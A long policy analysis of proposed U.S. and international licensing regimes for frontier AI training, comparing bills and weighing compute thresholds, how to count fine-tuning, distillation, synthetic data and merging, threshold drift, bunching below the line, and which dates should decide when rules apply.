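U.S. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology, chemistry or cyber operations.

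The bill would have created an office in the Commerce Department to design a test for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The developer would run the test before deployment and send the office the results. The office could then open a review, to be completed within 90 days, and prohibit deployment if the developer had not reduced those risks enough. The developer could ask for another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

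The office would also have written standards for safety testing during training, but its review powers would not have let it stop a run from starting. They applied to deployment, which the bill defined as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody, so a company could have used a dangerous model internally without triggering the review.

The 2024 bill also covered data centres with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, a thousand times ControlAI's figure. At full speed, such a centre could complete a covered run of 10^26 operations on its own in about 12 days.

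Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in the U.S. Senate. It also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, according to the unofficial tracker Congress Docket, and the Secretary of Energy could change the definition only by a rule that Congress approves.

Developers would have to join a testing programme at the Energy Department and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Deploying a system without meeting those duties would be illegal and carry a fine of at least $1 million per day. But the bill doesn't set a standard that systems must pass, so a developer that cooperates fully and gets an alarming test report would still have met the bill's condition for deployment. The requirement is therefore closer to compulsory testing than to a licence.

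Licensing could come later. Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommended licensing requirements. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

### The FRONTIER Act licenses the auditors

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would require organisations that check AI developers to be licensed. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026 with four others.

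*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets a technical threshold of 10^26 operations, counting the original run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modifications. A developer's duties then depend on its size, which the bill measures by revenue and AI spending, according to BillTrack50, an unofficial summary. A large developer would have to publish a safety framework, undergo annual audits and publish a report before deploying a new or substantially modified model. PolicyRisk, another unofficial summary, gives revenue thresholds of $50 million for large developers and $5 billion for very large ones.

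A very large developer would also have to hire an independent verification organisation to assess continuously whether its safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. A Commerce Department official would license these organisations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day.

Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than Congress can amend a statute. A familiar weakness of the arrangement is that the developer chooses and pays its verifier. According to PolicyRisk, the bill contains conflict-of-interest rules. The government could also revoke a verifier's licence, although it may not discover poor work until after an accident.

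The ordinary rules would not require developers to get permission to train or release a model. PolicyRisk reports one emergency power, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or limit a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that it was still in committee on 17 September, when Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November. He thought it could become part of a combined bill eligible for a floor vote in December. Like S. 2938 and the Sanders-Casar bill, HB9925 lapses if it isn't law by 3 January.

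### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Status | What sets the class | Main duties | Permission before training? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAIP model bill | Published April 2024 | At first 10^24 FLOP, then capabilities | Registration and monthly tests at medium concern; four permits at high concern | Yes, at high concern and above |
| ControlAI | Policy brief | 10^25 FLOP for training; 10^17 FLOP per second for data centres | Risk and shutdown plans; hardware tracking; declared uses | Yes |
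| Aguirre's risk tiers | Published 2025 | Autonomy, generality and intelligence; prohibition above 10^27 FLOP | Registration, safety cases and audits, depending on tier | Yes, for systems strong in all three traits |
| MIRI draft treaty | Published 2025 | 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Declaration and monitoring | Yes, from 10^22 FLOP; banned above 10^24 |
| S. 5616 | Lapsed January 2025 | More than 10^26 operations, plus type of model | Risk test and possible government review | No, but the government could block deployment |
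| S. 2938 | Introduced September 2025 | More than 10^26 operations | Join testing programme and supply information | No |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Introduced September 2026 | Reported as 10^25 operations, adjustable by the secretary | Immediate pause, then company charter, development plans and deployment approval | Yes, through the charter |
| FRONTIER Act | In House committee as of September 2026 | More than 10^26 operations, company revenue and AI spending | Safety framework, audits and, for the largest firms, a licensed verifier | No |

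### The case for requiring permission

The main argument for licensing is that some harms can't be undone. If a company publishes the weights of a model that helps people make biological weapons, a fine won't recover the copies. Disclosure laws leave officials to act after the company has published the weights.

Casar overstated the case in telling reporters that leaving firms to make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". Most Class I medical devices reach the market without review, and many products in other industries need no official approval. Legislators usually require prior permission only for activities in which a single failure could do great harm. The case for licensing a training run therefore depends on evidence that the run could do such harm, and the fact that aircraft and reactors need licences isn't evidence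 of that.

The main drawbacks of licensing are delay and official discretion. An official who wrongly approves a dangerous model may face a public inquiry, but few people will notice if the same official wrongly delays a useful one. This gives regulators a reason to be too cautious. Hospitals, for example, waited years for the NRC to fix its rules on germanium-68.

Officials could also abuse their discretion. CAIP's bill would let them consider an applicant's reputation, and thezvi warns that they could use this to refuse Elon Musk a permit or keep newcomers out. The Commerce Department's restrictions on two Anthropic models in June 2026 make this concern less hypothetical. A statute could limit such abuse by listing the grounds for refusal, requiring written reasons and allowing a quick appeal.

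Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in the United States, called CAIP's proposal an unconstitutional system of prior restraint (a rule that stops speech before it happens). Thezvi dismissed the criticism because he thinks such critics object to almost every bill, but that doesn't answer the legal point. How courts would treat a training run is unsettled.

### Judging a model that does not exist

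Since a model's dangerous abilities may come to light only after training, critics can reasonably ask what an official would be deciding beforehand.

An AI regulator can set licence conditions without predicting how a training run will turn out, just as a building inspector can require smoke alarms in every house without knowing which one will catch fire. The conditions could include secure storage for the weights, isolated test environments, and tests at fixed points in the run.

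Conditions of this kind could also address harm that arises in testing, such as the Hugging Face attack. S. 5616 and S. 2938 both define deployment as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody, so a review tied to deployment might have come too late. A training licence could have required better isolation from the start, though the regulator might not have thought to require it, and OpenAI's engineers might not have set it up correctly.

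CAIP's monthly tests are the most practical response in these proposals, because they move a run into a higher class when its measured abilities rise. But a benchmark may miss the ability that matters, and a model can improve a great deal in a month. Testing after a fixed amount of additional compute would fit training better than testing monthly.

A developer's predictions about how its model will develop deserve less weight than its plan for stopping a run. The predictions can be persuasive and still wrong, and a regulator that scores them may end up rewarding good writing. With the plan, officials can check whether the company has the means to carry it out.

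### Would licensing protect the largest companies?

Licensing can help established firms by making it harder for new ones to enter the market. People have worried about this with AI since at least May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recommended to a Senate committee that a new agency license the most capable models. A company that asks to be regulated may be sincere, but it may also expect smaller rivals to find the rules harder to meet.

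The size of the effect depends heavily on the threshold. Suppose one of the chips in the earlier examples costs $2 an hour to rent, a round figure for illustration. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) ÷ 3,600 ≈ 69 million chip-hours

and cost about $139 million. A run of 10^25 would cost about $14 million, and a run of 10^24 about $1.4 million. If the regulator charged the same fee as FDA charges for its full review of a Class III device, $636,732, the fee would add about 0.5% to the cost of the largest run, 5% to the middle one and 46% to the smallest. At 10^26, hardly any developer that can afford the computing would be put off by the fee. At 10^24, many could be.

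Waiting could cost far more. A developer that rented 20,000 of these chips and left them idle during a 60-day review would lose about $58 million. A large company would probably use the chips for other work while it waited. A start-up with one model and one cluster might have nothing else to run, so the same delay would hurt it more.

Small-business discounts on fees would therefore help less than quick decisions. A regulator could let developers apply before renting chips, and fix the requirements in advance so that they know whether they are likely to succeed. CAIP's scoring system would make this hard to predict because the bill leaves most of the criteria to the agency.

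### Can the regulator keep up?

The agency would need people who understand frontier models, and AI companies pay such people very well. CAIP's bill would let the agency pay 150% of normal federal salaries for many posts. It would also bar anyone who had worked at a frontier developer in the previous three years from holding a senior position. This would reduce conflicts of interest but exclude many of the people who know how training runs work.

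S. 5616 would have let the new office hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules and borrow staff from other agencies. ControlAI would fund its proposed regulator with industry fees, which also fund part of the FDA. Neither approach guarantees enough expertise, and no proposal contains a convincing estimate of how many applications a regulator would receive.

The workload depends on both the compute threshold and what requires a new application. Under CAIP's scheme, a developer with one high-concern model could need four permits, and then more after each substantial change. A company that updates its model every month could generate dozens of filings a year. If most of them are routine, officials will be tempted to approve all of them, including the few that matter, without much thought.

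A legislature also has to decide what happens if the agency is late. An understaffed agency would weaken a law like the American AI Security Act, which permits deployment if the agency misses its deadline. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, by contrast, the pause continues until the department is fully staffed, so a president who refused to appoint its leaders could prolong the pause indefinitely, perhaps without intending to.

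A compromise would let the agency extend its deadline once, with written reasons. If the agency still did not decide, the applicant could ask a court to order a decision but could not start a run in the highest class without approval.

The FRONTIER Act would move much of the work to private verifiers. They could pay higher salaries than the government but would hire from the same small group of experts. PolicyRisk reports that the bill has the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, monitor whether there are enough verifiers.

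### Moving training abroad

A national licence may lead developers to train elsewhere. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, have opposed a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena that competition with China is the argument he hears against safety rules.

Developers can avoid a licence more easily by relocating training if the licence depends only on where the chips are. An American company could rent a data centre abroad, train there, and bring the weights back. A legislature can prevent most of this by applying the requirement to any model offered in its market, wherever the developer trained it. S. 5616 included access by users in the United States in its definition of a covered model. The EU AI Act similarly applies to foreign providers that put models on the EU market.

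Market access is a strong incentive for a company that wants American customers. It has little influence on a foreign military or a foreign company that sells only in its own country, and it can't prevent an accident during training abroad. To address these gaps, the Sanders-Casar bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements and use policies such as export controls. MIRI's draft treaty would put the limits into an agreement between countries from the start.

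There is no direct evidence on how many developers would leave. Large data centres, specialised staff and export-controlled chips are hard to move quickly, so a modest licensing requirement probably wouldn't make many developers leave immediately. But a pause of unknown length would give companies a strong reason to build their next data centre elsewhere, and they could keep relocating after the pause ended.

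### License the company or the model?

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, argues for regulating companies. Duties would apply to a developer as an organisation, based on a trigger such as its spending on AI research. The compute used for a single model would matter less.

The argument is strong because many risks come from how a company works. Poor security can expose every model the company owns. A careless testing team can cause an accident with a model that nobody plans to release, and a company can combine several models into a more capable system. A regulator that supervises the company can examine these risks without first deciding whether each new version counts as a separate model.

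A bank supervisor regularly examines a bank's capital, management and controls but doesn't approve each loan. An AI supervisor could likewise inspect a developer's security and testing throughout the year, including between major training runs.

Company size is an imperfect guide to danger, though. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell. A revenue threshold would miss such a company however much computing it used, and so would the FRONTIER Act if it requires high revenue as well as high AI spending. Spending alone would be a better trigger, although the law would have to combine related companies' spending so that a developer couldn't stay under the threshold by splitting up.

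A licence for the whole company is also hard to revoke, because doing so could cut off millions of customers and hundreds of businesses that depend on the company's models. A regulator might therefore tolerate serious problems. Refusing permission for one training run does less damage, so the threat is more credible.

A regulator could combine company licences with permission for individual training runs. The company licence could cover security, staff and testing procedures, which change slowly. The developer would file a short notice for an ordinary run and seek separate permission only for one that goes well beyond its previous work. This would reduce the number of applications and let officials focus on unusual runs, but the scheme would still need a compute threshold or another measurable trigger to identify those runs.

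## Setting the compute line and counting what falls under it

A licensing law based on training compute must set a threshold, define which operations count towards it, and specify how officials can change the threshold later.

### Why legislators use compute

Developers need compute to train a model and can estimate the amount in advance, and outsiders can check it afterwards. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, adds that large amounts of compute cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. The article recommends using the threshold to select models for closer scrutiny, since compute alone doesn't show how harmful a model is.

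Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, describe two ways to estimate the total. One starts from the model's size and training data, as the rule of thumb given earlier does. The other starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of chips by their speed and running time. A regulator can compare the two. Suppose a developer declares a run of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but its cloud provider's records show 20,000 of the chips from the earlier examples working for 30 days:

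20,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (2.59 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

That is more than three times the declared figure. The developer may have an innocent explanation, such as experiments on the same chips, but the official knows to ask for one. The cloud provider can supply these records without seeing the developer's code or data.

#### How well compute tracks capability

The case for compute as a proxy for risk rests on scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's errors to the resources used to train it. As developers add compute, the model's error in predicting unfamiliar text falls smoothly. Practical abilities improve less regularly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when the scores jumped. Some researchers attribute such jumps to tests that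 mark answers only right or wrong, which hide gradual progress. In either case, an official can't tell from a compute figure which abilities a model will have.

The link has also weakened. Erben and colleagues point to models that improve their answers by computing for longer after a user asks a question, and to training data written by other models. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws aimed at ever larger pre-training runs would lose much of their effect if companies found other ways to improve their models.

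OpenAI may have done so later that year. According to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, GPT-5 probably needed less training compute than GPT-4.5 but outperformed it on tasks such as coding and search. Epoch AI attributes this to better post-training. In its rough illustration, a developer that once spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same overall performance with only $20 million of pre-training and the same spending on post-training.

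These figures cover only the final run. OpenAI's total research spending on compute probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 may well have cost more to develop than GPT-4.5. But under a statute that counts only the compute used to train the finished model, GPT-5 would have a lower total. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If that is right, GPT-5 fell below California's threshold of 10^26 even though it was the best model available at its release. The estimate could easily be too low by a factor of two, in which case GPT-4.5 was above the threshold and GPT-5's position is unknown.

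Epoch expected GPT-6 to reverse the decline, because developers could not keep expanding post-training at the same pace for much more than a year. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but there seems to be no public estimate of its compute to test the prediction against. As late as 24 November, Epoch's list of models above 10^25 FLOP contained none from 2026. The public therefore doesn't know how much compute the strongest closed models use, and a regulator would have to require developers to disclose it.

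### How many models a threshold would cover

Epoch's list contains 33 models that it estimates used at least 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, and it names 22 more that might have. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports around 20 models at or above the threshold in Epoch's data at the end of 2024.

Epoch describes its estimates as high-precision for only nine of the 33 models. For many of the others, it estimated compute from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That accuracy is good enough for research but would be a poor basis for prosecuting a company for training without a licence.

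Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected how many notable models would pass 10^26 FLOP under three assumptions about investment and competition.

| Scenario | Cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
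| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

In the median scenario, the count reaches 80 by 2028, so about 50 new models would cross the threshold in 2027, or roughly one a week. A small agency could handle that if each model required only one application. Raising the threshold to 10^27 would reduce the workload only temporarily, since Epoch expects more than 100 models above that figure by 2030.

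The forecast counts a base model and its post-trained versions as one model, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which DeepSeek built from it, count once. It does not account for the possibility that developers will change their plans to avoid regulation. The start of 2027 is weeks away, but without compute figures for 2026 models, nobody outside the companies can check the first column of results.

### What the statute should count

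Researchers often use "training compute" to mean only the final pre-training run. A statute that used this definition would leave out most of the compute a developer uses. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments.

Experiments don't normally contribute to the parameters of the final model, so there is little reason to count their compute toward that model's total. But they can still be dangerous, so a licensing law should compare each experiment with the threshold as a separate training run.

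The EU uses a broader definition. A recital in the AI Act includes computing used for methods intended to improve a model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that providers must count all computing that contributes directly to changes in the parameters. Erben and colleagues recommend the same default, excluding only computing that meets clear criteria. This default suits a licence because a new technique counts until somebody makes a good case for excluding it.

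#### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

If only the main training run counts, a developer can stop it at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, describe the next 4 × 10^25 as fine-tuning, and finish with a model above the 10^26 threshold that needs no licence. Executive Order 14110 left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted. California's vetoed SB 1047 counted it only if the starting model already exceeded the threshold. The FRONTIER Act would close this gap by counting compute cumulatively.

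Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the original training compute, and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, hosts more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. So Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, in one round or several combined.

The 15% comes from a scaling law in which a model's error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of 0.15. Pistillo and Villalobos take a 2% reduction in error as the smallest that they can confidently distinguish from chance. The compute needed for it is

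0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the original

or 14.4% more, which they round up.

This allowance would let a developer reach almost 1.15 × 10^26 FLOP without a licence. A bigger problem is that the calculation treats a FLOP of fine-tuning as no more useful than a FLOP of pre-training. In Epoch's illustration, the $2 million of post-training replaces $180 million of pre-training, yet it would fall within the allowance because it is only 10% of the $20 million spent on pre-training.

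It would be better to count all the post-training a developer does on its own model, since the developer has to keep compute records anyway. The 15% allowance makes more sense for outsiders who adapt someone else's model. But even full counting would raise the total in Epoch's example by only a tenth, so a regulator would still need to test the model to find out how much it had improved.

#### Synthetic data

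Developers increasingly train models on text generated by other models. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, compared with 6 for training on it, but the generating model may be much larger than the one being trained.

Suppose a model with 1 trillion parameters generates 5 trillion tokens, and a developer uses them to train a model with 70 billion parameters:

generation: 2 × 10^12 × (5 × 10^12) = 10^25 FLOP

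training: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^12) = 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP

Generating the data takes nearly five times as much compute as the training. If the law doesn't count that compute, the smaller model appears well below the EU threshold, although the whole project uses 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Developers can reasonably object that much synthetic data never reaches a final training set. The law could exclude the compute used to generate data that a developer then put aside. But if a model generates ten solutions to a problem and the developer keeps only the best, the compute used for the other nine should also count, because generating them was part of finding the best one.

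#### Distillation from a larger model

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos describe how a company could use this to avoid a rule that applies at release. It would train a teacher above the threshold, keep it private, and sell a student that falls below the threshold.

A training licence largely closes this loophole because a company needs permission to train the teacher model even if it never releases that model. A developer can still exploit the loophole if the teacher is another company's model or one trained abroad.

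Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two ways to cover distilled models. The law could include every student model whose teacher model exceeds the threshold, or it could divide the threshold by ten for distilled models, since distillation can cut the required compute by a factor of up to about ten.

The factor of ten is a loose estimate. It draws partly on comparisons of model size rather than compute, and one experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos cite found a saving of only 60%. The first fix is too broad, because it would cover a hobbyist who trains a tiny model on a chatbot's answers. Combining the two would work better. A student would need a licence if its teacher was above the threshold and its own training used at least a tenth of the threshold.

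Under EU guidance, a distilled model's total includes the compute used for the original model, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The same rule applies to a quantised model, whose parameters are stored less precisely to make it cheaper to run.

#### Expanding and merging models

A developer can also enlarge a trained model by adding parameters and training it further. The enlarged model learns faster than a new one of the same size because part of it is already trained. Studies that Pistillo and Villalobos collected found savings of 20% to 76%.

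If regulators count each stage's compute separately, both stages may fall below the threshold. Adding the stages together solves that problem but doesn't account for the compute that expansion saves. Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore halve the threshold for expanded models, to 5 × 10^25 FLOP in the United States and 5 × 10^24 in the EU, or cut it to 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^24 under a more cautious rule. Simple addition seems preferable for a first law, because regulators would otherwise need a different threshold for each training technique and would have to revise them as the techniques improved.

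Merging works in the other direction. A developer trains several models separately and then combines their parameters, for example by averaging them. Pistillo and Villalobos don't discuss this, but the loophole is similar. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, makes four copies, trains each on a different subject with another 1.5 × 10^25, and merges them. Each copy has a history of 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, below a threshold of 10^26. The merged model took

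6 × 10^25 + 4 × (1.5 × 10^25) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

The statute should define a merged model's compute as the total for all the training runs behind it, with their shared base counted only once. It should also require the developer to apply for a license when it plans to merge the models, because training is already over by the time it averages their parameters.

#### Inference

Inference is the use of a trained model to answer requests. A developer can often improve the answers by letting the model reason for longer or make many attempts. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute per request can substitute for about 100 times as much training compute. Beyond that the gains usually level off, except in mathematics and coding.

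They would convert the extra inference into training compute and add it to the total. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might normally use 10^11 FLOP per request. If the developer raised that to 10^14, the law would treat the model as having used 10^26 FLOP in training. (Pistillo and Villalobos print 10^15 in their example, but their conversion fits a thousandfold increase.)

This conversion is a poor fit for a training licence. The developer may not decide how long the model will reason until after training, and customers can often change the setting themselves. The same trained model would need a licence at one setting but not at another. Cost gives some protection, because each request becomes about a thousand times more expensive, but a wealthy user with one important problem might still pay. Conditions on deployment, including safety tests at the highest reasoning setting,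 would address the risk more directly.

### Counting the whole causal history

A proposal on an internet forum would close nearly all of these loopholes with one rule. Developers would count every computation since September 2021 that contributed to a run, including the training of any earlier model used as a starting point or a source of data, and of any model that the earlier one had learned from.

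The proposal sets two compute thresholds for training runs. Above the Frontier threshold, government or international inspectors would have to oversee the run, and they could pause it if the model became too dangerous for the precautions in place. Above the Horizon threshold, the run would be forbidden by default. An exception would need a supermajority of an expert board and the unanimous agreement of the participating countries.

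An operation's weight would also depend on how precisely the chip represents numbers. A multiplication with 4-bit numbers would count as 0.7 standard FLOP, and one with 16-bit numbers as 1.2. A developer could stop tracing the history at the point where the only inputs were random numbers and data that provably existed before September 2021.

The main difficulty is ordinary web text, because much of what has been published since 2022 contains chatbot output. Read literally, the rule would add the compute used to train those chatbots to the total for any run that uses such text. Epoch estimates that GPT-4's training used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A student project with a few paragraphs of GPT-4's writing in its training data could therefore exceed the EU threshold, however little compute the project itself used.

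A narrower version would count only models that the developer deliberately used, either by starting from their parameters or by generating or buying their output. This would keep most of the benefit. Developers already know which models they use in these ways, but they may not know how much compute another company used to build one. The regulator would have to supply that figure or an official estimate.

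### How a fixed threshold drifts

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^26 ÷ g^t after t years. Over three years the difference between plausible rates is very large:

| Yearly improvement | After one year | After three years | After five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
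| 1.8 times | 5.6 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5.3 × 10^24 |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^23 |
| 5.3 times | 1.9 × 10^25 | 6.7 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^22 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^22 |

The rates of 1.8 and 5.3 are the ends of the range Epoch reports from existing estimates. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 each year.

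If chip rental prices stayed at the level assumed earlier, matching today's $139 million run would cost about $5 million after three years of threefold improvement a year, or about $640,000 with sixfold improvement a year. The five-year figures are very uncertain because nobody knows whether these rates will last.

Meanwhile the largest developers keep using more compute, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year, many of them far behind the frontier. It also misses new models that are as capable as those the legislature originally wanted to license.

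Raising the threshold solves the first problem and makes the second worse, and lowering it does the reverse, so a legislature has to decide what the threshold is for. If it wants officials to examine models whose abilities nobody has seen before, the threshold should rise with the frontier. If it wants to control a known ability, such as giving useful help with biological weapons, the threshold should fall as that ability takes less compute to achieve. Erben and colleagues favour the first purpose and would set the threshold to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. That is the better use of a training licence, because a threshold that keeps falling will eventually cover thousands of developers, and no regulator could review all their plans in advance.

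### Who or what moves the line

A fixed number in a statute is easy to understand and hard for an official to abuse, and developers can plan around it years ahead. But only the legislature can correct it, and a court can overrule an agency that tries to change it without authority, as happened in the greenhouse-gas case.

An indexed threshold changes according to a formula. Under the forum proposal, thresholds would rise slightly every day on a published schedule, so that ending a pause wouldn't cause a sudden jump in capability. Experts could vote to lower them quickly if a discovery made training more efficient. A schedule gives developers certainty, but whoever sets it has to guess how fast the field will progress.

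The formula could instead set the line relative to the largest training runs. Epoch AI classes a model as frontier if it was among the top five by training compute when it came out. A law could use a similar test or set the line at a tenth of the largest known run. The largest run on Epoch's list is Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so a tenth would be 4.6 × 10^25. Of the 25 listed models with a numerical estimate, six exceed that threshold, compared with two above 10^26. This approach would also keep the workload manageable, since in Epoch's median scenario only 11 notable models in 2030 use more than a tenth of the compute of that year's largest run.

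A developer can't apply this formula itself, since it doesn't know what its rivals have trained. The regulator would have to collect each developer's figures in confidence and publish one threshold for the coming year. One enormous run could also raise the threshold enough to exempt every other company from the licence, including some with better models. A limit on how far the threshold can rise in a year would prevent that.

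Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. SB 1047 would have given a Californian agency a similar power from January 2027. An agency can respond to evidence that a formula leaves out, but it can also respond to lobbying, or do nothing. The EU threshold was still 10^25 in December 2026, even though a growing number of models exceeded it. Erben and colleagues propose regular reviews, which would at least require the agency to explain a decision to leave the threshold unchanged.

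A capability-based line depends on what the model can do. A draft of SB 1047 from May 2024 covered models that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. Such a test would adjust for better algorithms, but the legislature replaced it with a fixed compute threshold and a cost test. For a training licence, the developer would have to predict benchmark scores before training. A company that wanted to avoid the licence could predict low scores, and officials would find it hard to prove that the prediction was dishonest.

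The EU combines the two approaches. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) calls compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capability but uses it to decide which models are probably general-purpose. A model meets the indicator if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The rules don't apply to a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech, but they can apply to an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP.

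An equivalent licensing system would have a compute threshold above which developers must apply, a quick exemption process for large but narrow models, and a power for officials to require licenses for smaller models when test results justify it. Officials could use that power only during a training run or before the next round of training.

### Bunching just below the line

Any size threshold encourages people to stay just under it. Pistillo and Villalobos quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who argues that the EU threshold gives providers a reason to bring their models below it without making them less dangerous. No published study appears to have measured this effect for training compute, but economists have measured it for other thresholds.

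*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied French firms between 1995 and 2007. Many French labour laws, including the duty to set up a works council, apply once a firm has 50 employees. Without such a threshold, economists expect the number of firms to decline smoothly as size increases. The French data had more firms just below 50 employees, and fewer just above, than a smooth decline would predict.

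The economists used the size of this distortion to estimate what firms would pay to avoid the rules, and arrived at the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. They also estimated that the rules cost the country 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could adjust freely. The bunching is stronger evidence than the GDP figures, which depend heavily on assumptions about wages. Some firms may have misreported their headcount instead of staying small.

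An AI developer would give up less than a French firm by stopping short. Consider a company that plans a run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and cuts it by 10%, to 9.9 × 10^25. Under the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos use, its model's error would rise by a factor of

(1 ÷ 0.9)^0.15 ≈ 1.016

or 1.6%, less than the smallest difference they consider detectable. The company would avoid a 60-day review that, in the earlier example, could cost it $58 million in idle chips. Unless the licence brings some commercial advantage, it has every reason to make the cut.

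A regulator can reduce the reward for bunching by requiring developers to register any run at or above half the licensing threshold. Officials would then know about the runs just below the threshold and could inspect some of them, using cloud records to check the declared compute. The power to license a smaller model based on its test results would also help, because developers could no longer rely on staying under the threshold to avoid licensing. Statistical evidence of bunching will build up slowly, because a licensing office might see only 50 large training runs in a year, whereas the French study had data on the whole population of firms.

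## Choosing the date that decides which rules apply

A developer can avoid needing a licence by starting a training run early as well as by keeping it small. If only runs that start after a certain date need a licence, a developer can start its run the week before. How easily it can do this depends on which event the law uses to date a run and how much warning developers get.

### Events a law can date

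The start of training is the earliest candidate, and it suits a licence that a developer needs before training. A regulator can check the date against the cloud provider's records of when the chips became busy and against the developer's checkpoints, the copies of the parameters that engineers save during a run. With a cut-off of 1 January 2028, the licence would cover only runs that start on or after that day. But a developer could avoid it at almost no expense by training for an hour on 31 December, saving a checkpoint, and resuming in March with different data and ten times as many chips.

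If the law uses the date training ends instead, a developer can't secure legacy status by starting a run just before the cut-off, because every unfinished run counts as new. The final checkpoint and the drop in chip use are evidence of when training ended. But the developer decides when a run is over. It could declare a half-trained model finished on 31 December and call the rest of the training fine-tuning, so this test depends on a separate rule about which changes end legacy status.

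First internal use is the hardest event to prove. The evidence is mostly access logs and staff messages, which the company holds, and staff often try early checkpoints while training continues. If a company had trained a model before the cut-off but not yet used it, this test would treat the model as new, even if the company never meant to sell it. A developer could also get legacy status for a model by having a few engineers briefly use an early version before the cut-off.

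Customers, invoices and press reports can all confirm the date of a first release. A release test covers any model still unreleased at the cut-off, however long ago the developer trained it, but it never covers a model that the developer keeps internal. It can also apply too late, because testing can cause harm before a model has any customers. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 arose in testing. A developer can also manipulate the release date by selling early access to one friendly customer.

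A legislature can instead ignore a model's age and apply a duty to every deployment after a given day. Service logs show which models were running, and developers gain nothing by rushing to finish training before that day because old and new models face the same duty. A developer might still claim that a changed service was a continuation of the old deployment. This approach can't control training that is already over, and it is hard to enforce once thousands of people have downloaded a model's parameters.

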